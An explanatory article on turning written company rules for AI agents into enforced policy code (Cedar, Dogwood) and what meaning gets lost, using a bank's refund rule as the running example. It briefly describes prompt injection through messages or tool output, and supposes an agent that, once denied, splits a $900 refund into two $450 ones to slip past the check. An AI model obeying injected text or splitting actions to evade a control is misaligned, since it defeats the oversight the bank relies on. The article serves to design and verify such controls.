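# Compiling natural-language guardrails into policy code: what is enforced and what gets lost

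## From written rules to enforced code

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a rule or mechanism that keeps an AI system's behaviour within set limits. Organisations mostly write such rules in ordinary language, often in the same documents that tell human staff who may approve a refund or when to check a caller's identity. Policy code expresses rules in a formal or programming language, which a computer evaluates to permit or deny a request. Language models can now write policy code from a company's prose, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Unlike a statement in a programming language, which has one defined meaning, an English sentence may have several, and the resulting code enforces only one of them.

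### Where a rule can sit

Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an AI agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells software for running and restraining agents. The language model in the loop only produces text. Surrounding software reads that text and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is a structured request, with named arguments, to act through software.

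AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a retail bank's customer-service agent as its example. The agent can verify a caller, move money between the caller's accounts, file a dispute, refund a disputed charge and ask a supervisor to approve a charge. A refund call takes the account, the charge's identifier and the amount as arguments, and returns whether the refund went through. Tool names, arguments and return values like these make up most of the schema, the declared vocabulary of actions, entities and fields that policy code may refer to. Each call's result goes back to the model and influences its next step, as Hong, She and colleagues explain in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

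Suppose the bank wants to limit refunds. The easiest method is to add the rule to the model's instructions, the standing text it receives along with the customer's messages. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, call this a "best-effort" strategy, since the model often complies but sometimes does not. Hong and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks with narrow domains, such as airline customer service. When rules that software could have enforced appeared only in the instructions, violations occurred in 20% to 78% of tasks. On one of the benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and newer models may do better still. But the method does not guarantee a maximum failure rate, and an attacker can raise the rate through prompt injection, which means planting text in a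 message or a tool's output so that the model treats it as a command. Training the model to behave well also makes violations rarer without ruling any of them out.

Another option is a learned classifier, a separate model that reads the agent's messages or proposed calls and scores them for possible problems. Sometimes this is a language model acting as a judge. Classifiers can handle questions about meaning that comparing numbers can't settle, such as whether a customer's message is abusive. But they sometimes make mistakes, and nobody can prove in advance which inputs will cause them.

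The remaining option is a policy engine, a program outside the model that evaluates policy code on each tool call before the call runs. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in a sealed environment that connects to the outside world only through a gateway, where the engine sits. Programmers could instead write the same checks into each tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* acknowledges that such checks are more robust than instructions to the model, but argues that they become hard to audit when they are spread across many tools.

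These options can be combined. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policy code can use the output of AWS's learned content checks. One of the bank's rules denies any dispute filing whose description contains a US Social Security number, and its code compares a detector's confidence score with a threshold of 0.2. This is a content predicate, a condition in policy code that depends on the meaning of free text, which patterns or a model must judge. The code compares the score with 0.2 exactly, but this doesn't correct any errors the detector makes in scoring the text.

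### What a fixed verdict guarantees

The main attraction of a policy engine is that it is deterministic, so the same request with the same facts always gets the same verdict. Brooker gives the example of a cap that limits each refund to the original purchase price and each order to one refund. With that cap in the engine, the bank can work out the most it could lose on any order without studying the latest prompt injection attack. Even if a customer talks the model into issuing a $5,000 refund, the engine only checks the request against the cap, so the conversation can't change the verdict.

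The engine's verdict is only guaranteed to be the same when it receives the same facts, and some of those facts can come from the model. In an AWS example of a discount policy, the customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Someone who persuades the model can therefore change what the engine receives, but not how the engine evaluates it. Some rules also depend on earlier events. Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, evaluates one request at a time, so a rule about earlier approvals needs a record of them. Dogwood, a newer language that extends Cedar, supplies that record, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains. Two identical refund calls can then get different verdicts if a supervisor approves the charge between them.

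Deterministic enforcement is no evidence that a rule is correct. A model may misread an instruction only occasionally, but a miscoded rule gives the wrong answer every time the same case comes up. AWS gives two examples of policies that are valid code but plainly wrong. One permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible, so it never permits a refund. The other permits a bulk discount when the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it always permits the discount. Automated analysis catches both, because a policy that allows nothing or everything is suspicious whatever its author intended. A policy that blocks the wrong tenth of requests may not look suspicious. AWS's guide to writing Dogwood policies acknowledges that validation can establish that a policy is well formed and uses names from the schema, but that the document's owner must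 still judge whether it matches the author's meaning.

### How permits and prohibitions combine

A policy usually contains many rules, and the engine needs a fixed way to combine them. AWS documents Cedar's method, which Dogwood shares. A request that matches no rule gets a denial; this is default-deny. If any prohibition matches, the answer is also a denial, however many permits match too; this is deny-overrides. The engine allows a request only when at least one permit matches and no prohibition does. If A₁ to Aₘ are the sets of requests that the permits match, and F₁ to Fₙ the sets that the prohibitions match, then the permit set P, the set of all possible requests that the policy allows, is

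P = (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ) \ (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ)

where the backslash means "without". The formula makes it easy to predict what a slip will do. If a translator forgets a permit, P shrinks and the agent cannot do some legitimate work. If a translator forgets a prohibition, P grows wherever a permit already covers the same requests. A prohibition that is too broad is awkward to repair, since adding permits has no effect on it. AWS gives a case in which one rule permits Gold customers refunds under $100 and another forbids Gold and Platinum customers refunds under $500. The result is that no Gold customer gets a refund.

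The running example is a rule from AWS's bank: a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that same charge within the previous 30 minutes. In a default-deny language, this rule forbids large refunds unless a matching approval is on record. Because it only forbids, another rule has to permit refunds in the first place. For the exception to apply, the supervisor must have granted the approval, not just received a request for it. The approval must also be recent and concern the charge that the agent now wants to refund. Without the link between approval and charge, a supervisor's approval of one refund would also allow others.

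### Two kinds of error

Let I be the set of requests that the author of the rule means to allow, each taken together with its relevant facts, such as the approvals on record. Let P be the permit set of the code. The translation is exact when P = I. Otherwise at least one of two sets has something in it:

- P \ I, the requests that the code allows and the author would have denied. This is over-permission.
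- I \ P, the requests that the code denies and the author would have allowed. This is overblocking.

A single policy can contain both errors. For example, a translator might code the refund rule as "deny a refund of $500 or more unless a supervisor has approved a charge within the previous 30 minutes". This changes "above $500" to "$500 or more" and "that same charge" to "a charge". The eight requests below are invented, and another rule is assumed to permit refunds in general.

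| Request | Refund | Supervisor's decision on record | Author's intent | Coded policy | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $120 | None | Allow | Allow | |
| B | $500 | None | Allow | Deny | Overblocking |
| C | $740 | Yes to this charge, 10 minutes ago | Allow | Allow | |
| D | $740 | None | Deny | Deny | |
| E | $900 | Yes to another charge, 10 minutes ago | Deny | Allow | Over-permission |
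| F | $900 | Yes to this charge, 45 minutes ago | Deny | Deny | |
| G | $2,000 | No to this charge, 5 minutes ago | Deny | Deny | |
| H | $650 | Yes to another charge, 25 minutes ago | Deny | Allow | Over-permission |

Two standard measures, precision and recall, summarise how well the policy blocks requests. Precision is the share of blocked requests that the author would agree should be blocked. The policy blocks B, D, F and G, and all but B deserve it, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Recall is the share of requests deserving a block that get one. Five requests deserve it (D, E, F, G and H) and the policy blocks three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 60%.

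Overblocking lowers precision and over-permission lowers recall, so judging a policy requires both figures. A policy that denied all eight requests would have perfect recall but make the refund tool useless. A test suite of only forbidden requests can measure recall but cannot detect overblocking.

Both measures also depend on the traffic. Suppose the bank sells a service for exactly $500 and the log holds twenty more requests like B. The policy now blocks 24 requests, three of them correctly, and precision falls to 12.5%, although neither the code nor the author's intent has changed. So a precision figure from one company's log may not apply to another's, while the sets P \ I and I \ P stay the same wherever the policy runs.

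Some policy-writing tools reflect this two-sided view. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that first builds a "floor", a policy that allows only requests the final code must also allow, and a "ceiling", a limit on what the final code may allow. A correct floor guards against overblocking, and a correct ceiling guards against over-permission.

Sometimes the set I is itself unsettled. The bank's document caps the total "transferred" in 12 hours at $50,000 but doesn't specify whether blocked or failed transfers count. The translation AWS shows counts every attempt, which AWS defends as the safer reading for a cap, and it probably is. But until someone at the bank decides whether those transfers count, there is no correct answer to whether the code overblocks.

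### From hand-written policies to commercial services

People were writing permissions as code long before AI agents existed. Access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, has several policy languages, including XACML, Rego and Cedar. According to *Cedar* (2024), such languages are appealing because developers can move authorization logic out of an application's code into separate policies, then analyse those policies mathematically, for example to confirm that a rewrite leaves permissions unchanged. Writing the policies has always been the hard part, because the managers and auditors who know the requirements state them in prose, and few of them can program in a policy language. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that translation by hand is slow and needs experts. A single error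 can also open access that nobody intended.

Language models offered a way around the shortage of experts. In an early experiment described in *Introducing text2iam*, Matin used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn plain-language descriptions into access policies for AWS accounts. By 2025, researchers had applied the idea to agents. Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM Research built a pipeline that reads a company's policy document, links each rule to the tools it concerns, and generates code that runs checks before each call to those tools.

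Commercial services followed within months. AWS introduced AgentCore Policy on 2 December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). A customer describes a rule in English, the service converts it to Cedar, and a gateway checks every tool call against the result. The service left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which allows rules about earlier events, and later extended its authoring tool to produce Dogwood from whole policy documents. The newest service, AWS Greenlight, is in preview and uses a language model to draft policies from company documents and logs, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

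*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested translating 372 English access-control statements into Rego and concluded that the main challenge is interpreting and validating the English, since models can already produce the code.

### Where meaning can be lost

A rule passes through several stages between the document and an enforced verdict, and can lose part of its meaning at each:

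1. Selection. A sentence such as "exercise sound professional judgment" names no action and no condition, so no one can code it. If it sits beside the refund rule in the bank's document, only the refund rule reaches the engine.
2. Choice of language. Cedar alone cannot express "within the previous 30 minutes" as a search through past events. Dogwood can, but it has no way to ask whether today is a weekend or a bank holiday.
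3. Translation. The translator has to split compound sentences, match words to fields in the schema and keep every condition. It also has to get units right: if the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 means five dollars.
4. Checking. A validator will accept the miscoded refund rule above, because every name in it exists and the code is well formed.
5. Shifts in meaning that survive the checks. "More than" becomes "at least", an attempt stands in for a completed action, or a limit per customer turns into a limit per account.
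6. Observation. A supervisor who approves a refund by telephone leaves nothing in the agent's record, and the engine will deny a refund that the rule's author would allow.
7. Operation. An agent that meets a denial may try again in another way. It might split a $900 refund into two of $450, each of which the code allows.
8. Revision. Staff who see many denials may loosen the rule, and if they work only from the log of blocked calls, they will have no record there of the calls that the engine wrongly let through.

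## Which rules can be written as code

AWS's authoring tool splits a policy document into individual rules and checks which ones Dogwood can express before translating any. It translates those into code and returns the rest labelled as untranslatable. The check comes first because a tool that tried to translate every rule might turn one that Dogwood can't express into a policy that passes validation but enforces the wrong thing.

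Setting a rule aside affects the agent in the same way as forgetting to translate it. A missing prohibition can cause over-permission, and a missing permission, such as "agents may waive a late fee where that seems fair", can cause overblocking. Someone therefore has to read the list of returned rules and decide what to do with each.

### Four kinds of rule that the tool returns

AWS describes four common reasons for returning a rule, with an example of each from its retail bank.

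Some rules set no condition on any action. The bank's document tells agents to "exercise sound professional judgment" and to act in the customer's best financial interest. This requirement applies to everything the agent does, and nothing in the schema distinguishes compliant calls from noncompliant ones. AWS accepts that the requirement is real and assigns it to the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

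**Some rules require changing the text.** One says to redact any Social Security number in a dispute description before the bank stores it. The engine can permit or deny the filing, but it can't edit the text. It could deny the filing instead, but a customer who typed the number by mistake would then have no dispute on file, whereas redaction would have let the dispute go ahead. AWS's service can also suppress results on their way back from a tool or agent. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested a rule that suppresses a response containing an email address. The caller received an error in place of the whole response, so suppression doesn't delete one number and keep the rest.

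Some rules need a concept that the policy language lacks. One example is "Deny wire transfers on weekends and U.S. federal bank holidays." Dogwood can compare the current time with a date or a time of day, but it has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar. This limitation is specific to Dogwood. Turnkey's policy language accepts schedules that include a numbered day of the week, so it can express the weekend half of the rule directly.

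Even in Dogwood, the bank has workarounds. It could list next year's weekends and holidays as date ranges, but this would be tedious and need redoing every year. Or it could give the agent a tool that checks whether today is a business day, and permit a wire transfer only if that tool has returned "yes" within the past few minutes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains a rule of the same form, which allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier look-up returned.

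Which rules can be written as code also changes as policy languages develop. According to InfoQ, a common constraint is that an agent should stop contacting outside parties once it has accessed confidential data. Cedar alone could not express that, but Dogwood can.

**A scope the engine cannot observe.** The last example limits a customer to ten transfers per day across all of that customer's concurrent sessions. Dogwood can count transfers, but AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each session has its own history, that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that a new session starts a new count. A translator that dropped the words about concurrent sessions would produce valid code, but a customer with three sessions open could make thirty transfers a day. AWS warns that a per-session limit "is not a security control against a determined caller". The service also restricts each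 time window to 24 hours, so a monthly cap would not work even within one session. The bank's own transfer system has the account's full history, so it is a better place for both limits.

### How many rules qualify

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how much of a policy can be enforced by software. They first searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents) that test the security or safety of agents with tools. They then classified each benchmark by how it states the rules that agents should follow.

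| How the benchmark states its rules | Number of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| No rules stated | 49 |
| General goals with key terms undefined | 19 |
| Checkable rules for everything the agent does | 5 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks only | 2 |
| Too little information to classify | 5 |

A rule counted as checkable if someone with the rule and a record of the agent's actions could prove whether the agent had complied. An airline rule that the agent cannot help once any part of the flight has been flown is checkable, but "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" is not, because the benchmark never explains "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks met the test, and the five with agent-wide rules all covered agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that checkability is a matter of degree and that any cut-off would be arbitrary. Their count also reflects what researchers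 write down, and a bank with a compliance department probably has more explicit rules than a typical benchmark, although nobody in this survey checked.

The next step was to take individual requirements and ask whether ordinary software could enforce them. The team used the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the in-car assistant benchmark CAR-bench, and a medical-records benchmark, MedAgentBench, for which a language model wrote the policy. They discarded sentences that only give information, such as where a user's email address is stored, along with requirements that no agent behaviour could satisfy. For every remaining requirement they asked whether any of six methods would work:

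- checking a tool call's arguments against known data, for example that the person cancelling a ticket owns it
- rejecting output that doesn't fit a fixed format
- restricting the order of calls
- tracking where information flows
- asking the user to confirm through fixed software instead of through the model
- showing a fixed text instead of one that the model writes

The authors labelled the requirements by hand and settled borderline cases by discussion. For each requirement they judged enforceable, one author then built the check and tried it on the benchmark's data. The last column below shows their percentages converted to counts.

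| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable | Enforceable by argument checks alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 61 |

The total is 74%. Simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all medical, needed restrictions on order or tracking of information.

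The 74% doesn't generalize to a whole company handbook, because the team chose τ²-Bench and CAR-bench for their already checkable rules and asked the model for checkable rules in the medical case. The figure also includes requirements that a policy engine can't enforce by permitting or denying an action, such as showing a fixed text. Argument checks are the closest match to a policy engine's work, and they cover 61 of the 126 requirements, or 48%. An engine that records earlier calls could also enforce some of the confirmations and ordering rules, so its share for these three policies probably lies between a half and three quarters. Hong and colleagues call the 74% a conservative lower bound, since there may be enforcement methods they didn't consider.

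Most of the rules they could not enforce concern what the agent says or the order in which it asks for things. These include rules about tone, not making up information, and following a set procedure, such as asking for a traveller's details before details of the trip. The rest need common sense. For example, the τ²-Bench rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires someone to decide what counts as asking explicitly.

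### Words with uncertain edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a general account of this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A longer definition would only move the doubt to the words of the definition. Hart called this the "open texture" of general terms, a phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

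Hart gave two reasons why a rule's wording doesn't settle every case. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, nobody weighs children's enjoyment of toy cars against quiet in the park until someone brings a toy car there. Whoever applies the rule then has to choose between the two.

In a 1958 reply to an earlier version of the argument, Lon Fuller doubted that words alone settle even the easy cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the ban was meant for it. If Fuller is right, code that follows a rule's wording exactly can give the wrong result even when a term clearly applies, as well as in borderline cases.

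Policy code has no doubtful cases when it runs. The condition "amount > 500" is true or false for every whole number the refund tool can receive. Whoever decided what the code reads made Hart's choice in advance, possibly without noticing. The refund rule has open texture even though dollars are easy to count, because it is unclear whether a goodwill credit, for example, is a refund. The code applies the rule only to calls to one tool, so if the bank later adds a tool for goodwill credits and permits its use, a $900 credit will need no approval.

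Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) contrasts a rule that bans driving above 55 miles per hour with a standard that bans driving at an excessive speed. A rule specifies in advance what people may do, so whoever judges the case only has to establish the facts. Under a standard, they must also decide what was allowed. Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are worth writing when similar cases come up often.

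A standard can therefore become code if its author is willing to replace it with a proxy, a precise condition that roughly tracks what the standard is about. The code will then be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A speed limit of 55 forbids a safe 60 on an empty road and permits a dangerous 50 in fog. Hong and colleagues suggest a proxy for the compensation rule, which is to block the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" would get nothing. The agent could also still offer compensation in conversation, which the original rule covered, because that requires no tool call.

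### Two proxies for "urgent"

Suppose the bank gives its agent a tool for messaging customers and the instruction "only contact customers when it is urgent". Two possible proxies for "urgent" are a fraud rule and a deadline rule. The fraud rule would allow a message only if the bank's systems have tagged the event behind it as suspected fraud. The deadline rule would allow a message only if the event has a deadline within the next 24 hours. The seven cases in the table are invented, and the second column gives the author's own view of each.

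| Event | Author's intent | Fraud rule | Deadline rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious $3,000 payment, which the bank must release or cancel by 6 pm | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Fraud alert that the customer has already explained | Deny | Allow (wrong) | Deny |
| Savings offer that ends tonight | Deny | Deny | Allow (wrong) |
| Mortgage payment that will fail tomorrow morning because the account is $40 short | Allow | Deny (wrong) | Allow |
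| New bank card mailed to the customer's old address | Allow | Deny (wrong) | Deny (wrong) |
| Card number found in a leaked list but not yet misused | Allow | Allow | Deny (wrong) |
| Monthly statement ready | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Each proxy gets three cases wrong, allowing one message that the author would stop and blocking two that the author would send. Their mistakes mostly fall on different cases, so combining the proxies corrects some of them but not all. If the code allows a message when either condition holds, the mortgage warning and the leaked card number get through, but so do the explained alert and the savings offer. If the code requires both conditions, it allows no unwanted messages but blocks three that the customer needed. The card sent to the old address stays blocked either way. A further condition could cover it, but an eighth case might fit none of the conditions.

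To choose between these versions, the bank has to compare the harm of an unwanted message with the harm of a missed mortgage payment. It could put off that decision while the rule used the word "urgent". The fraud tag also has to come from the bank's own system, because anyone who persuades the model could change a tag the model supplies.

### Calling a classifier from the code

Another way to handle open texture is a content predicate, which keeps the standard and has a learned classifier apply it from inside the policy. AWS added this option to its policy service on 17 June 2026. According to Jinno, a consultant who built a working example, when a request reaches the gateway, the service sends the field that the policy specifies to the classifier, receives a score between 0 and 1, and inserts the score into the evaluation.

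A policy can prohibit violent language by denying a request when a classifier's score s(x) for the text x exceeds a threshold t. If the classifier can return different scores for the same text, the engine blocks x with probability Pr(s(x) > t), even though the rule's logic is deterministic.

Jinno's results suggest that this happens in practice. With the service's default threshold of 0.2 for violent content, a Japanese sentence threatening to beat someone up was blocked three times out of four. Jinno suspects the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a rate, but comparing a fixed score with a fixed threshold would have produced the same result each time.

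According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the score for harmful content measures how strongly a text matches a category such as violence, not how sure the classifier is. The score for personal data, such as the Social Security number in a dispute filing, does measure confidence. Harmful-content scores also take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a small change to a threshold may have no effect. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* illustrates tuning by lowering a violence threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. If the policy service uses the six-value scores, both thresholds block only texts scored 0.8 or 1.0. However, changing a rule from "greater than 0.2" to "at least 0.2" would make the policy also block milder texts, those scored 0.2.

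AWS recommends choosing a threshold by first running the policy for days or weeks in a mode that records its verdicts without enforcing them. Staff then label a sample of the texts as acceptable or not, and compute precision and recall at each possible threshold. A low threshold blocks legitimate requests, and a high one may let threats through. This is sound practice, but it doesn't remove the open texture, because the people who label the sample still have to decide whether an angry customer's figure of speech is a threat. The quality of those decisions limits how good the threshold can be.

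Combining a classifier with exact conditions limits the damage when the classifier misses something. One of AWS's sample policies permits a transfer only if the session's total over 24 hours stays under 60,000, the request's text contains no account number, and the caller is not in a blocked group. If the classifier overlooks an account number, the cap and the group restriction still apply. But the policy refuses a legitimate transfer if the classifier detects an account number that isn't there. A check that fails to run can also block legitimate calls. Jinno wrote one policy to cover two AI model services, and it denied every ordinary request to one of them because the gateway could not evaluate the check there. Splitting the policy in two solved the problem.

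These built-in checks cover harmful content, attacks on the model's instructions, and sensitive information, so the bank could not use them to decide whether a message is urgent. It would have to supply its own classifier as a tool and have Dogwood require a recent positive result before each message. It would also have to choose which text the classifier reads. An agent's draft about a savings offer that ends tonight may sound urgent without being so, so the bank's record of the underlying event would be a safer input.

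### What to do with the remainder

When the tool returns a rule, AWS suggests rewriting it, moving it to another control, or leaving it as a human process. Rewriting is easy when the author had a definite meaning in mind but left it out. For example, AWS points out that "recently" can't be translated, but "within the past 30 minutes" can. Rewriting is harder when the author never had a definite meaning, as with "urgent", because it then means deciding what the bank wants.

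Some rules, such as those about tone or not making things up, have to stay with the model. For the rule against making things up, Hong and colleagues suggest using a second model as a judge. Moving other rules into code may help the model follow the ones that remain, because the bank can delete the moved rules from the model's instructions, and models tend to follow a short list of instructions better than a long one. Hong and colleagues would still keep some of the enforced rules in the instructions, so that the agent follows them from the start instead of trying something the code will deny.

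The refund rule shows how code can enforce a judgment that a person makes. The bank's document doesn't define when a refund above $500 is justified. A supervisor decides each case, and the policy code checks only for a matching, recent approval. In Kaplow's terms, the supervisor applies a standard, and the code applies a rule about the supervisor's decision.

The bank could treat messages the same way. The engine would then guarantee that no message goes out without approval, but a busy supervisor may approve messages that aren't urgent, and a fraud warning at three in the morning would have to wait until someone is awake. As a compromise, the bank could send a message automatically when both proxies indicate that it is urgent and refer the rest to the supervisor. That would send one of the seven cases in the table automatically and leave six for the supervisor.

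## Policy languages and what can be proved in them

Once the bank has a rule that software can enforce, the choice of policy language affects whether the rule can be expressed and how much anyone can learn about the policy before an agent runs under it. Testing checks the policy's verdicts on some requests, while a proof covers every request the schema allows, which is far more than anyone could test. Computers can generally prove less about policies written in more expressive languages.

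### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and optional conditions. The scope covers the principal, meaning whoever is acting, along with the action and the resource. Everything else about the request, including the tool's arguments, sits in a record called the context. Here is the refund rule, with invented names and amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
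    principal,
    action == Action::"refund_charge",
    resource
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"refund_charge",
    resource
)
when   { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.recentApprovals.contains(context.chargeId) };
```

The first rule permits refunds in general. The words "principal" and "resource" on their own match any caller and any resource, so only the action line narrows the rule. The second rule has the same scope but forbids refunds. Its "when" line limits the prohibition to refunds above $500, and its "unless" line exempts any charge whose identifier is in a set called recentApprovals.

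The schema declares that the amount is a whole number, the identifier is text and recentApprovals is a set of texts. Cedar's validator rejects a policy that misspells a field or compares the amount with a word. These checks matter because a rule that runs into an error doesn't match. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) defines a rule as matching only if its conditions evaluate to true. If an error stops the refund prohibition from matching, the general permit still applies and the refund goes through.

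Nothing in this policy mentions supervisors or 30 minutes. Cedar has no access to earlier requests, so the bank's own software has to supply the approval. It must keep a record of supervisors' decisions, discard refusals and anything older than 30 minutes, and list the charges that still have approvals in recentApprovals with each request. Cedar then checks only that the approval belongs to the charge. If the bank's software fails to discard old approvals, the agent can issue a refund on yesterday's approval even though the policy contains no mistake.

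The bank's software could instead send Cedar a single true-or-false fact called "approved". This would shorten the policy but leave the link between approval and charge outside it. Alternatively, the software could send the time of each approval and let Cedar compare times. A proof about the policy covers less of the rule when the bank leaves more of it to its own software.

### Comparing two policies with a solver

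The miscoded refund rule, which says "$500 or more" and accepts a recent approval of any charge, can also be written in Cedar. It keeps the permit and the scope and replaces the conditions of the prohibition with this line:

```
when { context.amount >= 500 && context.recentApprovals.isEmpty() };
```

Call this policy A and the correct version B. Does A allow anything that B forbids? If it doesn't, every request in A's permit set is also in B's, which in symbols is P_A ⊆ P_B. Write a for the amount, c for the charge and S for the set of recently approved charges. For refund requests, the two permit sets are then:

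- P_A: a < 500, or S is not empty
- P_B: a ≤ 500, or c is in S

A counterexample to the inclusion is a request that meets the first condition and fails the second:

(a < 500 or S ≠ ∅) and a > 500 and c ∉ S

An amount above 500 can't also be below 500, so S must contain something other than c. A solver would return values such as a = 501, c = "charge-1" and S = {"charge-2"}. The earlier table of requests shows the same over-permission.

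Swapping the policies gives the opposite question, whether B allows anything that A forbids:

(a ≤ 500 or c ∈ S) and a ≥ 500 and S = ∅

Nothing belongs to an empty set, so the only remaining solution is an amount of exactly 500. A tester who picked amounts at random would probably never try 500, but a solver will find it.

The solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true and has built-in rules for numbers, text and sets. If there are none, it reports the formula as unsatisfiable, which proves that no such request exists. Cedar's symbolic compiler produces the formulas from the policy and the schema. According to *AutoCedar*, inclusion and equivalence of permit sets are decidable for the part of Cedar that the compiler supports, so in principle the procedure always ends with a correct answer. Cedar's designers made this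 possible by leaving out features such as loops, so that a policy becomes a formula of limited size.

Cedar's command-line tool has built-in checks for inclusion, equivalence, and policies that allow everything or deny everything. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes another tool, which classifies one policy relative to another as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. A and B are incomparable because each allows something the other forbids. Changing "at least 500" to "more than 500" in A would make it strictly more permissive than B, and then also restoring the link to the charge would make the two equivalent.

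AWS gives an example of overblocking. A photo-sharing application has one rule that lets people view photos they own and any public image file. A programmer splits it into three tidier rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports it as less permissive because the prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the rule about public images makes the two versions equivalent.

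The compiler could contain mistakes, so AWS has proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Torlak, who works at AWS, extended these proofs to cover the conversion of the solver's answer into a usable counterexample. In one of Torlak's examples, a learning platform's policy lets anyone take introductory computer science courses. When the analysis checks whether the policy denies everything, the solver's raw answer includes a course category that is its own ancestor, which can't happen in real Cedar data. A verified step repairs the answer and returns a valid request, in which a user named Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". Torlak's proofs also caught subtle bugs during development. They don't cover the solver, so users have to trust it.

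The checks are fast enough to run on every edit. In Torlak's tests on eight example applications, each query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The checks found possible authoring mistakes in three of the applications.

A solver can also report counterexamples that never occur in practice, because it considers every request that fits the schema. Cedar's schema can declare that the refund amount is a whole number but not that it is positive, so a counterexample might be a refund of minus three dollars.

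The larger limitation is that the solver compares code with other code, not with the English sentence. Someone has to write B before the solver can compare A with it. Suppose the bank meant $500 per customer per day, but both A and B set the limit at $500 per refund. A proof that A and B are equivalent would not reveal the error. The floors and ceilings in *AutoCedar* are one attempt to provide a better reference for the comparison, but they also depend on someone's reading of the text.

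### Looking back with Dogwood

Dogwood lets the policy itself search for the approval. The version below replaces the Cedar prohibition, again with invented tool names:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___refund_charge",
    resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
when temporal {
    !(formerly within 30m
        AgentCore::Action::"Bank___ask_supervisor"::response{
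            eventResource: resource,
            input.chargeId: context.input.chargeId,
            output.approved: true
        })
};
```

The scope and the first "when" line work as they do in Cedar. The words "when temporal" start a block that can check the session's history. Inside it, "formerly within 30m" looks for at least one matching event in the last 30 minutes, and the exclamation mark reverses the result, so the prohibition applies when there is none. The next line specifies both the tool that asks a supervisor and the kind of event to look for. As AWS explains, the engine records a "request" event when it authorizes a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds, and an "error" when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

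The lines in the inner braces narrow the match. AWS requires the eventResource line in every such pattern to tie the past event to the same resource as the current request. The chargeId line ties the approval to the charge the agent is now trying to refund, and the last line excludes refusals. The policy now contains the whole rule, including the parts that the Cedar version left to the bank's software.

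The rule depends on two permits, one that allows refunds, as before, and one that allows the agent to ask the supervisor. The engine records a denied call as an error, which a search for responses will never find, so without the second permit the bank would block every refund above $500.

The rule also lets one approval cover any number of refunds of the same charge for half an hour. To make each approval work only once, the bank can use Dogwood's "since" operator to require that no refund has gone through since the latest approval. Other operators count events or add up amounts. AWS allows at most three temporal operators in a policy and 25 temporal policies in an engine, which could be too few for a bank with a long handbook.

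Dogwood's interpreter does much the same job as the bank's software did in the Cedar version. According to InfoQ, it turns each temporal condition into a field in the Cedar context, fills in the field from the event history, and then asks Cedar for a decision. This process takes longer as the history grows. The bigger drawback is that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, so nobody can run the comparison of A and B on the Dogwood version. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of adding the feature to Cedar.

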